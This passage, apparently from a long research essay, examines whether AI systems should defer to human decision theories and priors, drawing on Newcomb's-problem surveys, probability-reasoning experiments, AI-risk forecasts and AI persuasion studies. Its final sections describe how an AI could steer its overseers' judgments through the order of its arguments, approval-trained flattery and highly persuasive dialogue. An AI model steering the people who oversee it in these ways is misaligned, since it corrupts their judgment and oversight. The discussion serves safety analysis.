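Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a large panel. Let n be the number of judges and r the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average opinion of the panel is then only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent judges:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

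If the correlation were just 0.1, the 752 philosophers who took a side would be equivalent to about 10 independent judges, and the 45 specialists to about eight. Recruiting thousands more philosophers would not raise the number above 10. If every specialist had taken the answer from one textbook, their votes would count only as much as its author's, and the odds would be 1.5 to 1 instead of 25,000 to 1. Nobody knows the real correlation. AI models, most of which take one box, don't obviously add independent votes either, because they were trained on the same arguments.

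The argument for majorities also assumes that each judge does better than chance. If each of the 45 had a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 9% of the time, and adding more such judges would lower that chance. Decision theorists have no track record on Newcomb's problem to show that they do better than chance. The argument further assumes that the judges are all answering the same question and that it has a right answer. Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that surveys of philosophers are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it.

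### Whether specialists have learned the right answer

The simplest explanation for the specialists' majority is that two-boxing is correct and people discover this by studying decision theory. Among those who took a side in 2009, 47% of undergraduates, 60% of faculty and 70% of specialists favored two boxes, as one would expect if people were learning. The experiments on non-philosophers also fit this explanation. Many more people took the $1,000 after working through all four outcomes, as decision theorists routinely do.

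But the same pattern would appear if training misled people. Elga jokes about this in a play about a professor, an expert on avoiding shocks, who gets shocked because he puts his finger in electrical outlets. Children, animals and freshmen never get shocked, because they haven't taken his course on advanced causal decision theory.

Philosophers also don't usually accept that specialists must be right because they are specialists. In 2020, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Few atheists would regard this as strong evidence for God, since believers have an obvious reason to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say their data do not show whether people choose a specialty because of their views or change their views because of the specialty, or whether specialists' opinions tend to be true.

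Among specialists who took a side, two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers by 3.4 to 1, compared with 1.17 to 1 among other philosophers. Selection alone would explain this gap, without anybody changing their mind, if two-boxers were about 2.9 times as likely as one-boxers to become decision theorists. That factor is not unreasonably large, since the same calculation for belief in God gives about 17. One-boxers might well avoid a field whose standard theory they consider mistaken, or leave it early.

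Opinions in other fields provide a rough test of whether careful reasoning in general leads people to two-boxing. If it does, logicians and philosophers of mathematics should favor two-boxing more than most philosophers do. At leading departments, logicians chose two boxes over one by 43% to 26%, about the same as philosophers generally (43% to 28%). Philosophers of mathematics were closer to even, at 37% to 32%, though there were only 19 of them. After decision theory, the field with the largest lead for two boxes was the philosophy of gender, race and sexuality, with 13 respondents. These figures suggest that decision theorists favor two boxes more because of something particular to their field than because of analytical skill, but that could be the field's arguments as easily as its culture.

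A philosopher's broader outlook doesn't explain much of their answer either. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that atheists in the 2009 survey were more likely than theists to take two boxes. The correlation was 0.125, so belief in God accounted for less than 2% of the variation in answers. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers grouped philosophical views by how strongly they went together, and one-boxing was not closely tied to any other view. They also tested whether the order of questions affected the answers, and only two effects in 9,900 comparisons passed their strictest test. Neither involved Newcomb's problem. A person's answer therefore seems to depend mostly on what they have read and thought about this puzzle.

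If so, it matters which arguments people have read. The same post notes that nearly all LessWrong posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and that readers felt some social pressure to agree. In a poll on the site, more than half of respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing. Academic specialists presumably know the arguments on both sides better, but most of their colleagues favor two-boxing.

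The post's author, who would take one box, expects that graduate students would move somewhat toward one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that can inspect one another's code. He doubts this would turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into a majority of nine to one for one-boxing. To separate learning from social influence, researchers could teach the strongest arguments for both sides to students with no stake in the subject, and vary which side the teacher favored. The specialists' majority would be weak evidence about the right answer if the students followed the teacher, but much stronger evidence if most of them settled on the same answer whichever side the teacher favored.

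### Whether the problem is too vague

People who disagree about Newcomb's problem might be imagining different predictors. The survey question had seven words, whereas Neal needs 13 conditions to state the problem fully. He would take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, but only one if it simulates people's thoughts. If a two-boxer pictured the first kind of predictor and a one-boxer the second, both would be right, and the limits on accuracy would no longer apply.

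Even "highly accurate" is ambiguous, as the philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975. Suppose 99 people out of 100 take both boxes, and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone. It is right 99% of the time, but the one person who takes only the opaque box finds it empty. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. The two theories disagree only if the predictor is good at recognizing both kinds of people, which is what people posing the problem usually intend.

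David Wolpert and Benford also consider the problem incompletely specified. They give two readings, and the prediction depends statistically on the choice in only the first. Neal objects that the second reading drops the puzzle's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. This criticism seems fair, because hardly anyone would see a reason to leave $1,000 behind if the prediction had nothing to do with the choice.

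Vagueness probably explains some of the disagreement among people new to the puzzle, since small changes in its presentation had large effects on non-philosophers. It is a weaker explanation for specialists, who know what the problem is supposed to stipulate. The 22 specialists at leading departments could have answered that the question was too unclear or that there was no fact of the matter, but apparently none did. Five chose one box and 16 chose two, with one person apparently counted in both groups for accepting a combination, and the remaining two were undecided. Some may have had doubts and answered anyway, but as a group they treated it as a real question and still disagreed.

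Papers that claim to resolve the puzzle have not brought agreement either. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, classes it as a kind of illusion. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for one-boxing because a rational person's mental states are coherent over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a proper follow-through. On their view, taking both boxes would be inconsistent with the state of mind that the predictor examined. Neal replies that people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion.

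Neal hopes everyone will see that two-boxing is correct in his realistic scenarios, where a predictor uses ordinary statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate. Researchers could test this by giving his full description to specialists who now take one box. If most of them changed their answer, vagueness would have caused much of the disagreement. But committed evidential decision theorists have no reason to change theirs, because Neal designed the scenarios so that their theory still recommends taking one box.

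### Whether the two sides answer different questions

Two-boxers may be asking which act is best now, while one-boxers ask which policy or disposition is best to have. If so, each side could be right about its own question. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a dialogue in which the causal decision theorist James Joyce grants that it would be better to be the one-boxing type but still recommends taking both boxes.

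The game-show experiments included a partial test of whether ordinary two-boxers think the same way. Participants imagined waking up after a night out, unable to remember what they had chosen, and said what they would prefer to learn. A two-boxer who shared Joyce's view should hope to learn that she had refused the $1,000, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. In the second experiment, 56 of the 61 people who took the money preferred to learn that they had taken it. They may have wanted to hear that they had done what they thought was right. But the result is no evidence that they distinguished the best act from the best type of person to be, so it is doubtful that ordinary two-boxers have the specialists' reasons for their choice.

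Another version of this idea is that one-boxers identify with their decision algorithm, which also runs inside the predictor, while two-boxers identify with their physical body. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives it little support. Of 18 specialists at leading departments, 67% thought that personal identity depends on psychology and 17% that it depends on biology. Among philosophers generally, the figures were 44% and 20%. Specialists therefore seem less likely than other philosophers to identify with their bodies, although they take two boxes more often.

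The distinction between acts and policies probably explains a good part of the difference between LessWrong, where many people think about which algorithm to program, and academic philosophy. It can't explain all of it, because evidential decision theorists hold that taking one box is the rational act for someone already facing the boxes, and causal decision theorists deny this. To measure the disagreement that remains, a survey could ask specialists separately which act is rational and which disposition they would build into an AI.

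### How much the split counts against human judges

The split is good evidence that an AI shouldn't simply adopt the current majority view. If there is a right answer, the profession as a whole has done little better than chance, and the specialists' larger majority could reflect knowledge, selection or a shared mistake. An AI could allow for all of these. Suppose it starts undecided and gives a 30% chance to the possibility that specialists have really learned something, in which case their majority would be right 90% of the time. Otherwise it treats their majority as no better than a coin toss:

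0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The AI would be 62% confident in two-boxing. The 30% and 90% are only guesses, but any reasonable guesses would leave the AI much less confident than Condorcet's argument would.

The low ceiling on accuracy is a concern for decisions involving copies and predictors, but it should not be extended to everyday decisions, on which the main theories agree.

The split is also fairly discouraging evidence about whether people correct their mistakes in decision theory. The balance of opinion barely changed over 11 years, even among philosophers who answered both surveys, although they could all read the same literature. But most of the philosophers surveyed work on other subjects and may not have thought about the problem again, so this is a weak test of the sustained reflection that Christiano's proposal relies on. Still, an AI probably should not expect people to agree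 on a decision theory just because a decade has passed.

Of the 1,785 philosophers who completed the survey in 2020, 40% skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, and many others declined to choose a side. This counts modestly in their favor, because people who admit that they don't know are easier for an AI to work with than people who are confidently wrong. The AI can hold off on irreversible decisions while they remain unsure. By that standard, the lopsided results for specialists and LessWrong users are more troubling than the nearly even split across the profession. The two groups favor opposite answers, so one of them is mostly wrong if there is a right answer, and neither has convinced the other.

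## What is known about human priors

A person can start from poor priors or reason badly from good ones, and an AI that relied on human probabilities would inherit either fault. Psychologists have studied people's reasoning for more than half a century, because they can check it against the laws of probability without knowing which prior is right. Researchers can directly test the quality of the priors only on questions whose answers eventually become known.

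### Reasoning from a prior

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to forget how common something was to begin with once new evidence arrives. Casscells and colleagues (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 students and staff at Harvard's medical school about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. How likely is someone with a positive result to have the disease? Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, assuming that the test never misses it, and about 50 healthy people test positive too:

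1 / (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

"Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results" (1978) asked 60 medical students and physicians at Harvard teaching hospitals how likely it is that a person who tests positive for a disease has it, if the disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test has a 5% false positive rate. Almost half answered 95%, and only 11 gave the right answer, about 2%. The question had told them the prior, 1 in 1,000, and most of them didn't use it.

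The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things to be more probable together than one of them is alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

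Some of these errors come from how researchers word the question. When the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the medical problem using numbers of people instead of percentages, about three-quarters of their participants solved it. Showing people a correct argument doesn't always help, though. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 people the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the argument that Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Of these people, 65% found the argument from resemblance more convincing.

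Such mistakes are a fairly minor problem for deference. An AI can do the arithmetic itself once people supply the starting probabilities, and few people would insist on 95% after counting the 51 positive tests. It is harder to know what to do when people break a rule and don't think they have made a mistake.

### Choices that break the common rules

The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* gives a standard version, which is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

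| Gamble | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | $0 | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

According to *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, people generally prefer A to B, and D to C. Let u be the value a person places on each prize, with u($0) = 0. If she maximizes expected utility, her two choices imply:

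A over B: u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.89 × u($1 million), so 0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million)

D over C: 0.10 × u($5 million) > 0.11 × u($1 million)

These choices contradict each other however she values the prizes. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the first 11 tickets should matter. On those tickets, the two decisions are identical. The principle that a shared outcome shouldn't affect a choice is called independence, or in a closely related form, the sure-thing principle. It is part of both causal and evidential decision theory. Allais thought the choices were reasonable, because a prudent person may value certainty and only gamble A offers it.

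Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) attacked the idea that people have probabilities for everything. Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Both times, they choose the bet with a known chance of winning. If these people had a prior, their first preference would mean that they thought red more probable than black, and their second would mean the opposite, since a yellow ball wins both of the bets in that choice.

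Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly, and that many reasonable people, on reflection, don't wish to change their choices. This is a problem for Demski's policy alignment, in which the AI multiplies the user's values by the user's probabilities. If the user chooses as Ellsberg describes, there may be no probabilities to use. The AI would have to invent some, and the user might reject whichever it picked.

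### Showing people the rule they broke

Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory Allais and Ellsberg were criticizing, at first chose the way Allais predicted. He then arranged the gambles by ticket number, as in the table above, convinced himself that he had made an error, and reversed his preference for D over C (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020). If most people did the same after seeing the principle, an AI could treat their original choices as mistakes and rely on their considered judgment. Allais took the opposite view, that the principle should be tested against the considered choices of rational people.

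Mongin (2017), a history of the Allais paradox, describes a 1968 experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which 38 business people made choices, read arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, and then discussed their answers with the experimenter. They moved toward the principle during the interviews, but the experimenter may have talked them into it.

Slovic and Tversky (1974) therefore replaced the interview with another round of choices. Each of their 29 participants first read an argument against their own earlier choices. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument, and those who had followed it read Allais's. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 broke the principle. The sample was small and no money was at stake. In another version, 39 new participants rated both arguments before making any choices. They rated the argument for the principle higher, but then tended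 to choose against it. According to Mongin, Slovic and Tversky didn't know how to reconcile their results and drew no overall conclusion.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, added money and made people state their principles beforehand. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

1. They saw six rules in the form of diagrams and decided whether each rule should choose for them. The rule of transitivity, for example, gives A rather than C to anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C. Between 82% and 90% accepted each rule. Only about 11% accepted the opposites of these rules, which the researchers had included to catch people who agree to anything.
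2. They chose between lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence on 500 people online. The table gives the share of conflicts that ended in each way, leaving out a few in which people did something else.

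| Rule | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposites of the six rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people who resolved a conflict between a rule and their own choices usually kept the rule, which supports Savage. The support is strongest for simple rules such as transitivity, where people corrected their violations 66% of the time. The support is much weaker for independence, the rule Savage and Allais disagreed about. The online results are weaker still, because participants changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence as often as to fit independence. Many of them may have been tired, confused, or willing to follow any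 rule they had once accepted.

The online participants also took a test of whether they stop to check tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to correct their choices as to give up independence (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If careful thinkers reliably came to accept Savage's view, the high scorers would have favored correcting their choices more strongly than the low scorers did.

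Later experiments cast some doubt on his view. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the standard ones look better than they were, so they left the absurd rules out. They let 237 people review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the rules, such as avoiding regret at just missing a larger prize. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and accepted the rule at the end, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the rule. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional.

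Herweg and colleagues avoided rules that involve mixtures of lotteries, so they didn't test independence in its general form. But Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data and repeated part of the experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that adding an unchosen option shouldn't change a choice, but not for independence. They suggest that people may not recognize that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out.

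### What counts as someone's reflective judgment

These experiments are short, but they are among the few that let people reflect on their own principles of choice, as Christiano's proposal requires. Suppose a user prefers A to B and D to C, but also accepts independence, which these preferences together violate. Her AI would have to determine whether her choices or her principle is mistaken. Automatically correcting every violation of independence in the laboratory would have matched what people went on to do in only about a third of cases.

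How an AI should respond depends on why people leave a conflict unresolved. If they have understood independence and rejected it, an AI that imposes it is overruling them. If they haven't understood it, more explanation might help. If they are just tired, the AI should ask another day. In one version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. The increase suggests that fatigue explains part of the result, and that an AI shouldn't ask its overseers a hundred such questions in a row.

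Small changes in procedure also affected which side people seemed to take. Slovic and Tversky's participants favored the principle when they graded arguments and Allais's pattern when they chose. People appeared to correct their mistakes under Nielsen and Rehbeck's design but to stand by their choices under Herweg's. Anyone who builds a process of idealized reflection has to make the same procedural decisions, such as whether to show people their conflicts one at a time or all together. Longer reflection might make these details matter less, but nobody has run an experiment long enough to show that it does.

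### Priors that the world can check

A person can reason coherently from poor starting probabilities, and subjective Bayesians would find no fault in her reasoning. The best evidence that people can form good probabilities comes from forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency held tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events, mostly within about the next year. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that a tutorial lasting about an hour, which included advice to start from base rates, improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The best participants, whom they call superforecasters, were well calibrated, meaning that events they considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

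People can choose good starting probabilities in some fields, and can learn to choose better ones. But it helped a great deal that the people studied answered hundreds of questions, saw the results within months, and could usually find similar cases in the past. Tetlock's earlier research on experts found that their accuracy fell toward chance for events about five years away.

Enough evidence also makes many bad priors harmless. For example, two people with different priors about a coin can come to agree after enough tosses. If an AI can gather that much evidence before it acts, it hardly matters whose prior it uses.

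### A long argument about AI risk

Experienced people start with very different views on whether advanced AI will destroy humanity, which is a question of fact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an attempt to reduce this disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical read and discussed each other's arguments and made forecasts. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the skeptics were superforecasters. They estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and of a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. The last column of the table shows the concerned group's odds divided by the skeptics' odds.

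| Median forecast | Concerned | Skeptical | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% | 333 |
| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The two groups barely changed their views. A ratio of 208 isn't large for a question people can test. In the coin example, eight heads in a row would more than offset it. But nobody could supply evidence that strong about the year 2100.

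The researchers found little sign that the disagreement arose because participants had been lazy or had misunderstood one another. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of it. The participants had searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to the institute's summary, learning the answer to one of the top questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap, or 1 percentage point out of 20.

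Longer-term expectations and general outlook mattered more. Skeptics tended to stress that societies change slowly and that humanity has survived a great deal, so they wanted very strong evidence for such an unprecedented claim. Concerned participants would find it more surprising if people stayed in control of machines far more capable than themselves. Each group thus placed the burden of proof on the other, which is close to having different priors. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Josh Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the study, presents it as an exploration of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

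The two sides nearly agree about the next thousand years, which makes their disagreement look less fundamental. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also notes that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe over that period. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about how fast things will happen and which outcomes count. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it is a poor guide to how often discussion changes people's minds in general.

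Waiting to see who was right wouldn't settle much. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the skeptics will have given that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the concerned group 80%:

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

Survival would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the skeptics' view by only 1.25. About 21 separate questions like this one would all have to end well for the evidence to favor the skeptics by 100 to 1. Weather forecasters can build up such a record in a month, but whether humanity survives the twenty-first century can be tested only once.

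### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Shorter-range questions about AI now have answers. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized a forecasting contest that included a question about MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best AI model to score about 50% by 2025, and a model reached that score in 2022. In a larger tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, superforecasters and experts also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on such tests.

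These errors suggest that good calibration in one field doesn't guarantee it in another. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on political questions, where a forecaster who expects little to change is usually right. The same expectation would have led to poor forecasts about AI.

The missed forecasts all depend on how fast AI improves, so one wrong assumption could have produced every error, and they shouldn't count as separate failures. They also concern what AI can do, and are much weaker evidence about whether it will cause a catastrophe. A skeptic from the 2023 study could accept that AI has improved faster than expected and change their view of the risk only slightly, since participants had judged that news from before 2030 wouldn't change their views much. But their surprise at the speed of AI progress would give them some reason to doubt that judgment too.

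### Sleeping Beauty

Some questions about probability remain open even when everyone agrees on the facts and the arithmetic. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga popularized among philosophers in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, not knowing which day it is, what probability should she give to heads?

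"Halfers" answer one-half, because the coin is fair and Beauty seems to have learned nothing about it, since she knew all along that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer one-third, because if the experiment were run 1,000 times, there would be about 500 awakenings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

Each answer has awkward consequences. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, a halfer who had divided the probability of tails equally between the two days must raise the probability of heads to two-thirds, even if the experimenters haven't tossed the coin yet. Thirders have trouble in cosmology. Suppose two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. If people weight theories by observers, as thirders weight the coin by awakenings, they should be almost certain of the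 theory with more observers before anyone does an experiment to decide between the two.

Scoring Beauty's answers doesn't help. Let q be the probability she gives to heads, and let her pay the squared distance between q and the truth. Her average penalty depends on how often she pays:

At every awakening: 0.5 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × 2 × q², which is smallest when q is 1/3

Once per experiment: 0.5 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × q², which is smallest when q is 1/2

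In the Sleeping Beauty problem, as in Newcomb's problem, people who disagree about the answer can also disagree about how to test it. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, according to PhilPeople, about 28% favored one-third, 19% favored one-half, and more than half gave some other answer. If exactly one of the first two answers is right, at most about 60% of those who chose between them were correct. That is close to the limit for Newcomb's problem, though this dispute is about probability rather than which act is rational.

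### Where feedback and evidence don't reach

An AI can reasonably rely on human priors when people have had practice on similar questions, or when evidence will soon correct those priors. Neither condition holds for hypotheses that predict the same observations, though people sometimes agree about these anyway. In the PhilPeople results, for example, 80% of philosophers accept that there is an external world people can know about, even though a perfect illusion would look the same.

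They agree much less about why the constants of physics seem to lie in the narrow range that permits life. Among them, 17% favor a designer, 15% favor many universes, 32% think there is no explanation, and 22% deny that there is anything to explain. New physics might narrow these choices, but a designer and a large enough collection of universes could each produce what people see. Humans therefore have no single prior on this question for an AI to adopt, and averaging their priors would give a number that hardly anyone believes.

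Unprecedented events pose a more practical problem, because an AI might have to act on its estimate of their probability. In the game of Chicken, Alice should swerve if her prior probability that the other driver is crazy is above 1 in 10. An AI that bargains with an unfamiliar AI may need a similar estimate, and neither it nor its overseers will have a record of past cases to consult. People's estimates may also be too unstable to use. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in some number". If estimates of the chance that an opponent is crazy varied even a thousandth as much, the overseers' choice of format could determine whether the AI swerved.

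## Whether an AI can steer the judgments it defers to

When an AI consults people about a decision theory or a prior, it usually writes the question. It chooses what to explain first, which examples to use, and whether to ask for a percentage or odds. If these choices can change the answer, the AI partly controls the judgment it is supposed to follow.

Suppose developers reward an AI whenever a person approves of what it did. The AI can earn approval by doing things she would have approved of anyway, or by changing what she approves of. Both earn the same reward, so training strengthens whichever works. On an obscure question, changing her mind may well be easier.

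### A verdict that depends on the order

Dana oversees an AI and has never heard of Newcomb's problem. The AI gives her two arguments. One is that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million. The other is that the money is already in place, so leaving $1,000 behind gains nothing. She starts with even odds on the two choices. Suppose an argument multiplies the odds in its favor by 4 if she hears it first, but only by 2 if she hears it second, because by then she has begun to form a view.

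| What Dana hears first | Her odds on one-boxing | Her confidence in one-boxing | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for one box | 1 × 4 / 2, or 2 to 1 | 67% | One box |
| The argument for two boxes | 1 / 4 × 2, or 1 to 2 | 33% | Two boxes |

Dana hears the same two arguments in either order, and neither contains a lie. But telling the AI to do whatever she thinks is right after hearing both no longer settles what it should do, because the order it picks determines what she will think. If the AI has already taken both boxes and presents the arguments in a random order, she approves half the time. If it presents the argument for taking both boxes first, she always approves. These numbers are invented, though order did influence philosophers' verdicts on trolley cases.

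Carlsmith describes an AI that can tell that a person's answer to a question would depend on how the AI explained it. The AI can't avoid choosing an explanation by leaving the choice to her, because it would have to explain the question to ask her. It could ask which order of explanation she prefers, but it would have to explain why the order matters, and it could do that in more than one way too.

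Carlsmith thinks people poorly understand which ways of influencing someone are manipulative. Direct brainwashing clearly is, but emotional rhetoric is a harder case. He would postpone many philosophical problems until safe AIs can help with them, but he worries that this one is more urgent, because most of the advanced AIs that people would turn to for help will already be in a position to manipulate them.

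### Deliberate and unintended corruption

Dai distinguishes between AIs that corrupt people's values intentionally and those that do so by accident. His two main posts on the subject date from December 2018, according to LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* page.

In the intentional case, someone uses an AI to change other people's minds for their own benefit. For example, a company whose AI bargains with yours would gain if you came to believe that giving in to threats is rational. The attacker can easily measure success by checking whether you now agree, but the defender can't identify manipulation that way, because good arguments change minds too. An assistant as capable as the attacker's AI could perhaps predict that a message will change your mind and warn you, but it could make that prediction without knowing whether you would be right to change it.

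An AI can steer your judgment by accident, without an attacker. If you ask a loyal AI for the most convincing case for updateless decision theory, it searches through thousands of possible arguments for the one you will find most convincing, and that argument may exploit a weakness in your reasoning.

Shah sees intentional corruption of others' values mainly as a problem of incentives. He suggests finding out whether people would have reasons to do it, and then changing those reasons through policy. Dai doesn't object but wants technical work as well. Such policy can do little about accidental corruption, since nobody is trying to cause it.

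Developers who sincerely want an honest adviser may still train a system to win people over if they reward it for approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company traced the problem partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Why nobody would notice the mistake

If an AI talks someone into causal decision theory, she may never find out whether that was a mistake. Even if she faced a real predictor in Newcomb's problem, took both boxes and left with only $1,000, the result wouldn't show her that she was wrong, because her new theory would have led her to expect it. A mistake in a prior about hypotheses that predict the same observations would be just as hard to discover.

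She won't notice this by using her own judgment either. People who score priors by their present beliefs normally rate their own prior best, whatever it is. So if an AI has changed her prior, she will prefer the new one to the old one whether or not the change was an improvement. Her satisfaction afterwards is no evidence that the AI treated her fairly.

Agreement among people is only weak evidence that a philosophical view is right. Carlsmith points out that people can observe where philosophical opinions converge, but that whether the consensus is right is a separate question. The evidence is even weaker when an AI may have created the consensus by steering people's judgments. If most people learned about Newcomb's problem from the same few models, their answers would mostly reflect those models' explanations, and asking more people would add little independent evidence.

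### How far a conversation can move people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average and raised agreement with that position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

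Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy tested, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral outlook. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

One of their methods is very close to the mechanism in Dana's case. They trained a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. The method made openly available models more persuasive and also less accurate, although nobody had asked them to mislead. Other ways of gaining persuasiveness had a similar cost:

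| Comparison | Gain in persuasion | Rise in share of inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the highest-scoring reply, open models | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | 3.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Most persuasive combination of methods, compared with the average | 6.5 points | 13.7 points |

The falsehoods were probably a by-product. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a developer might be able to train a model to be both accurate and very persuasive. That would be better than a model that is persuasive but says false things, but it wouldn't rule out a case like Dana's, where the AI never said anything false.

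*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved listeners 4.6 points further than they did. Among listeners who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

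Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy AI than on its audiences. They also warn that misaligned AIs could influence the people who audit them.

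Among 2,782 people who rated their views again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that waiting before recording a verdict is an easy precaution. An AI that asks for a decision right after its own explanation does so when its influence is greatest. But waiting helps less if people keep consulting the AI in the meantime.

None of these experiments tested views on decision theory or priors, and it is hard to say whether AI would be more or less persuasive on those topics. Its advantage over humans seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem offers few facts to cite. But most overseers would be new to Newcomb's problem, whereas people have usually had years to form their political opinions. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among listeners who knew less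 about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

### Flattery and moral advice

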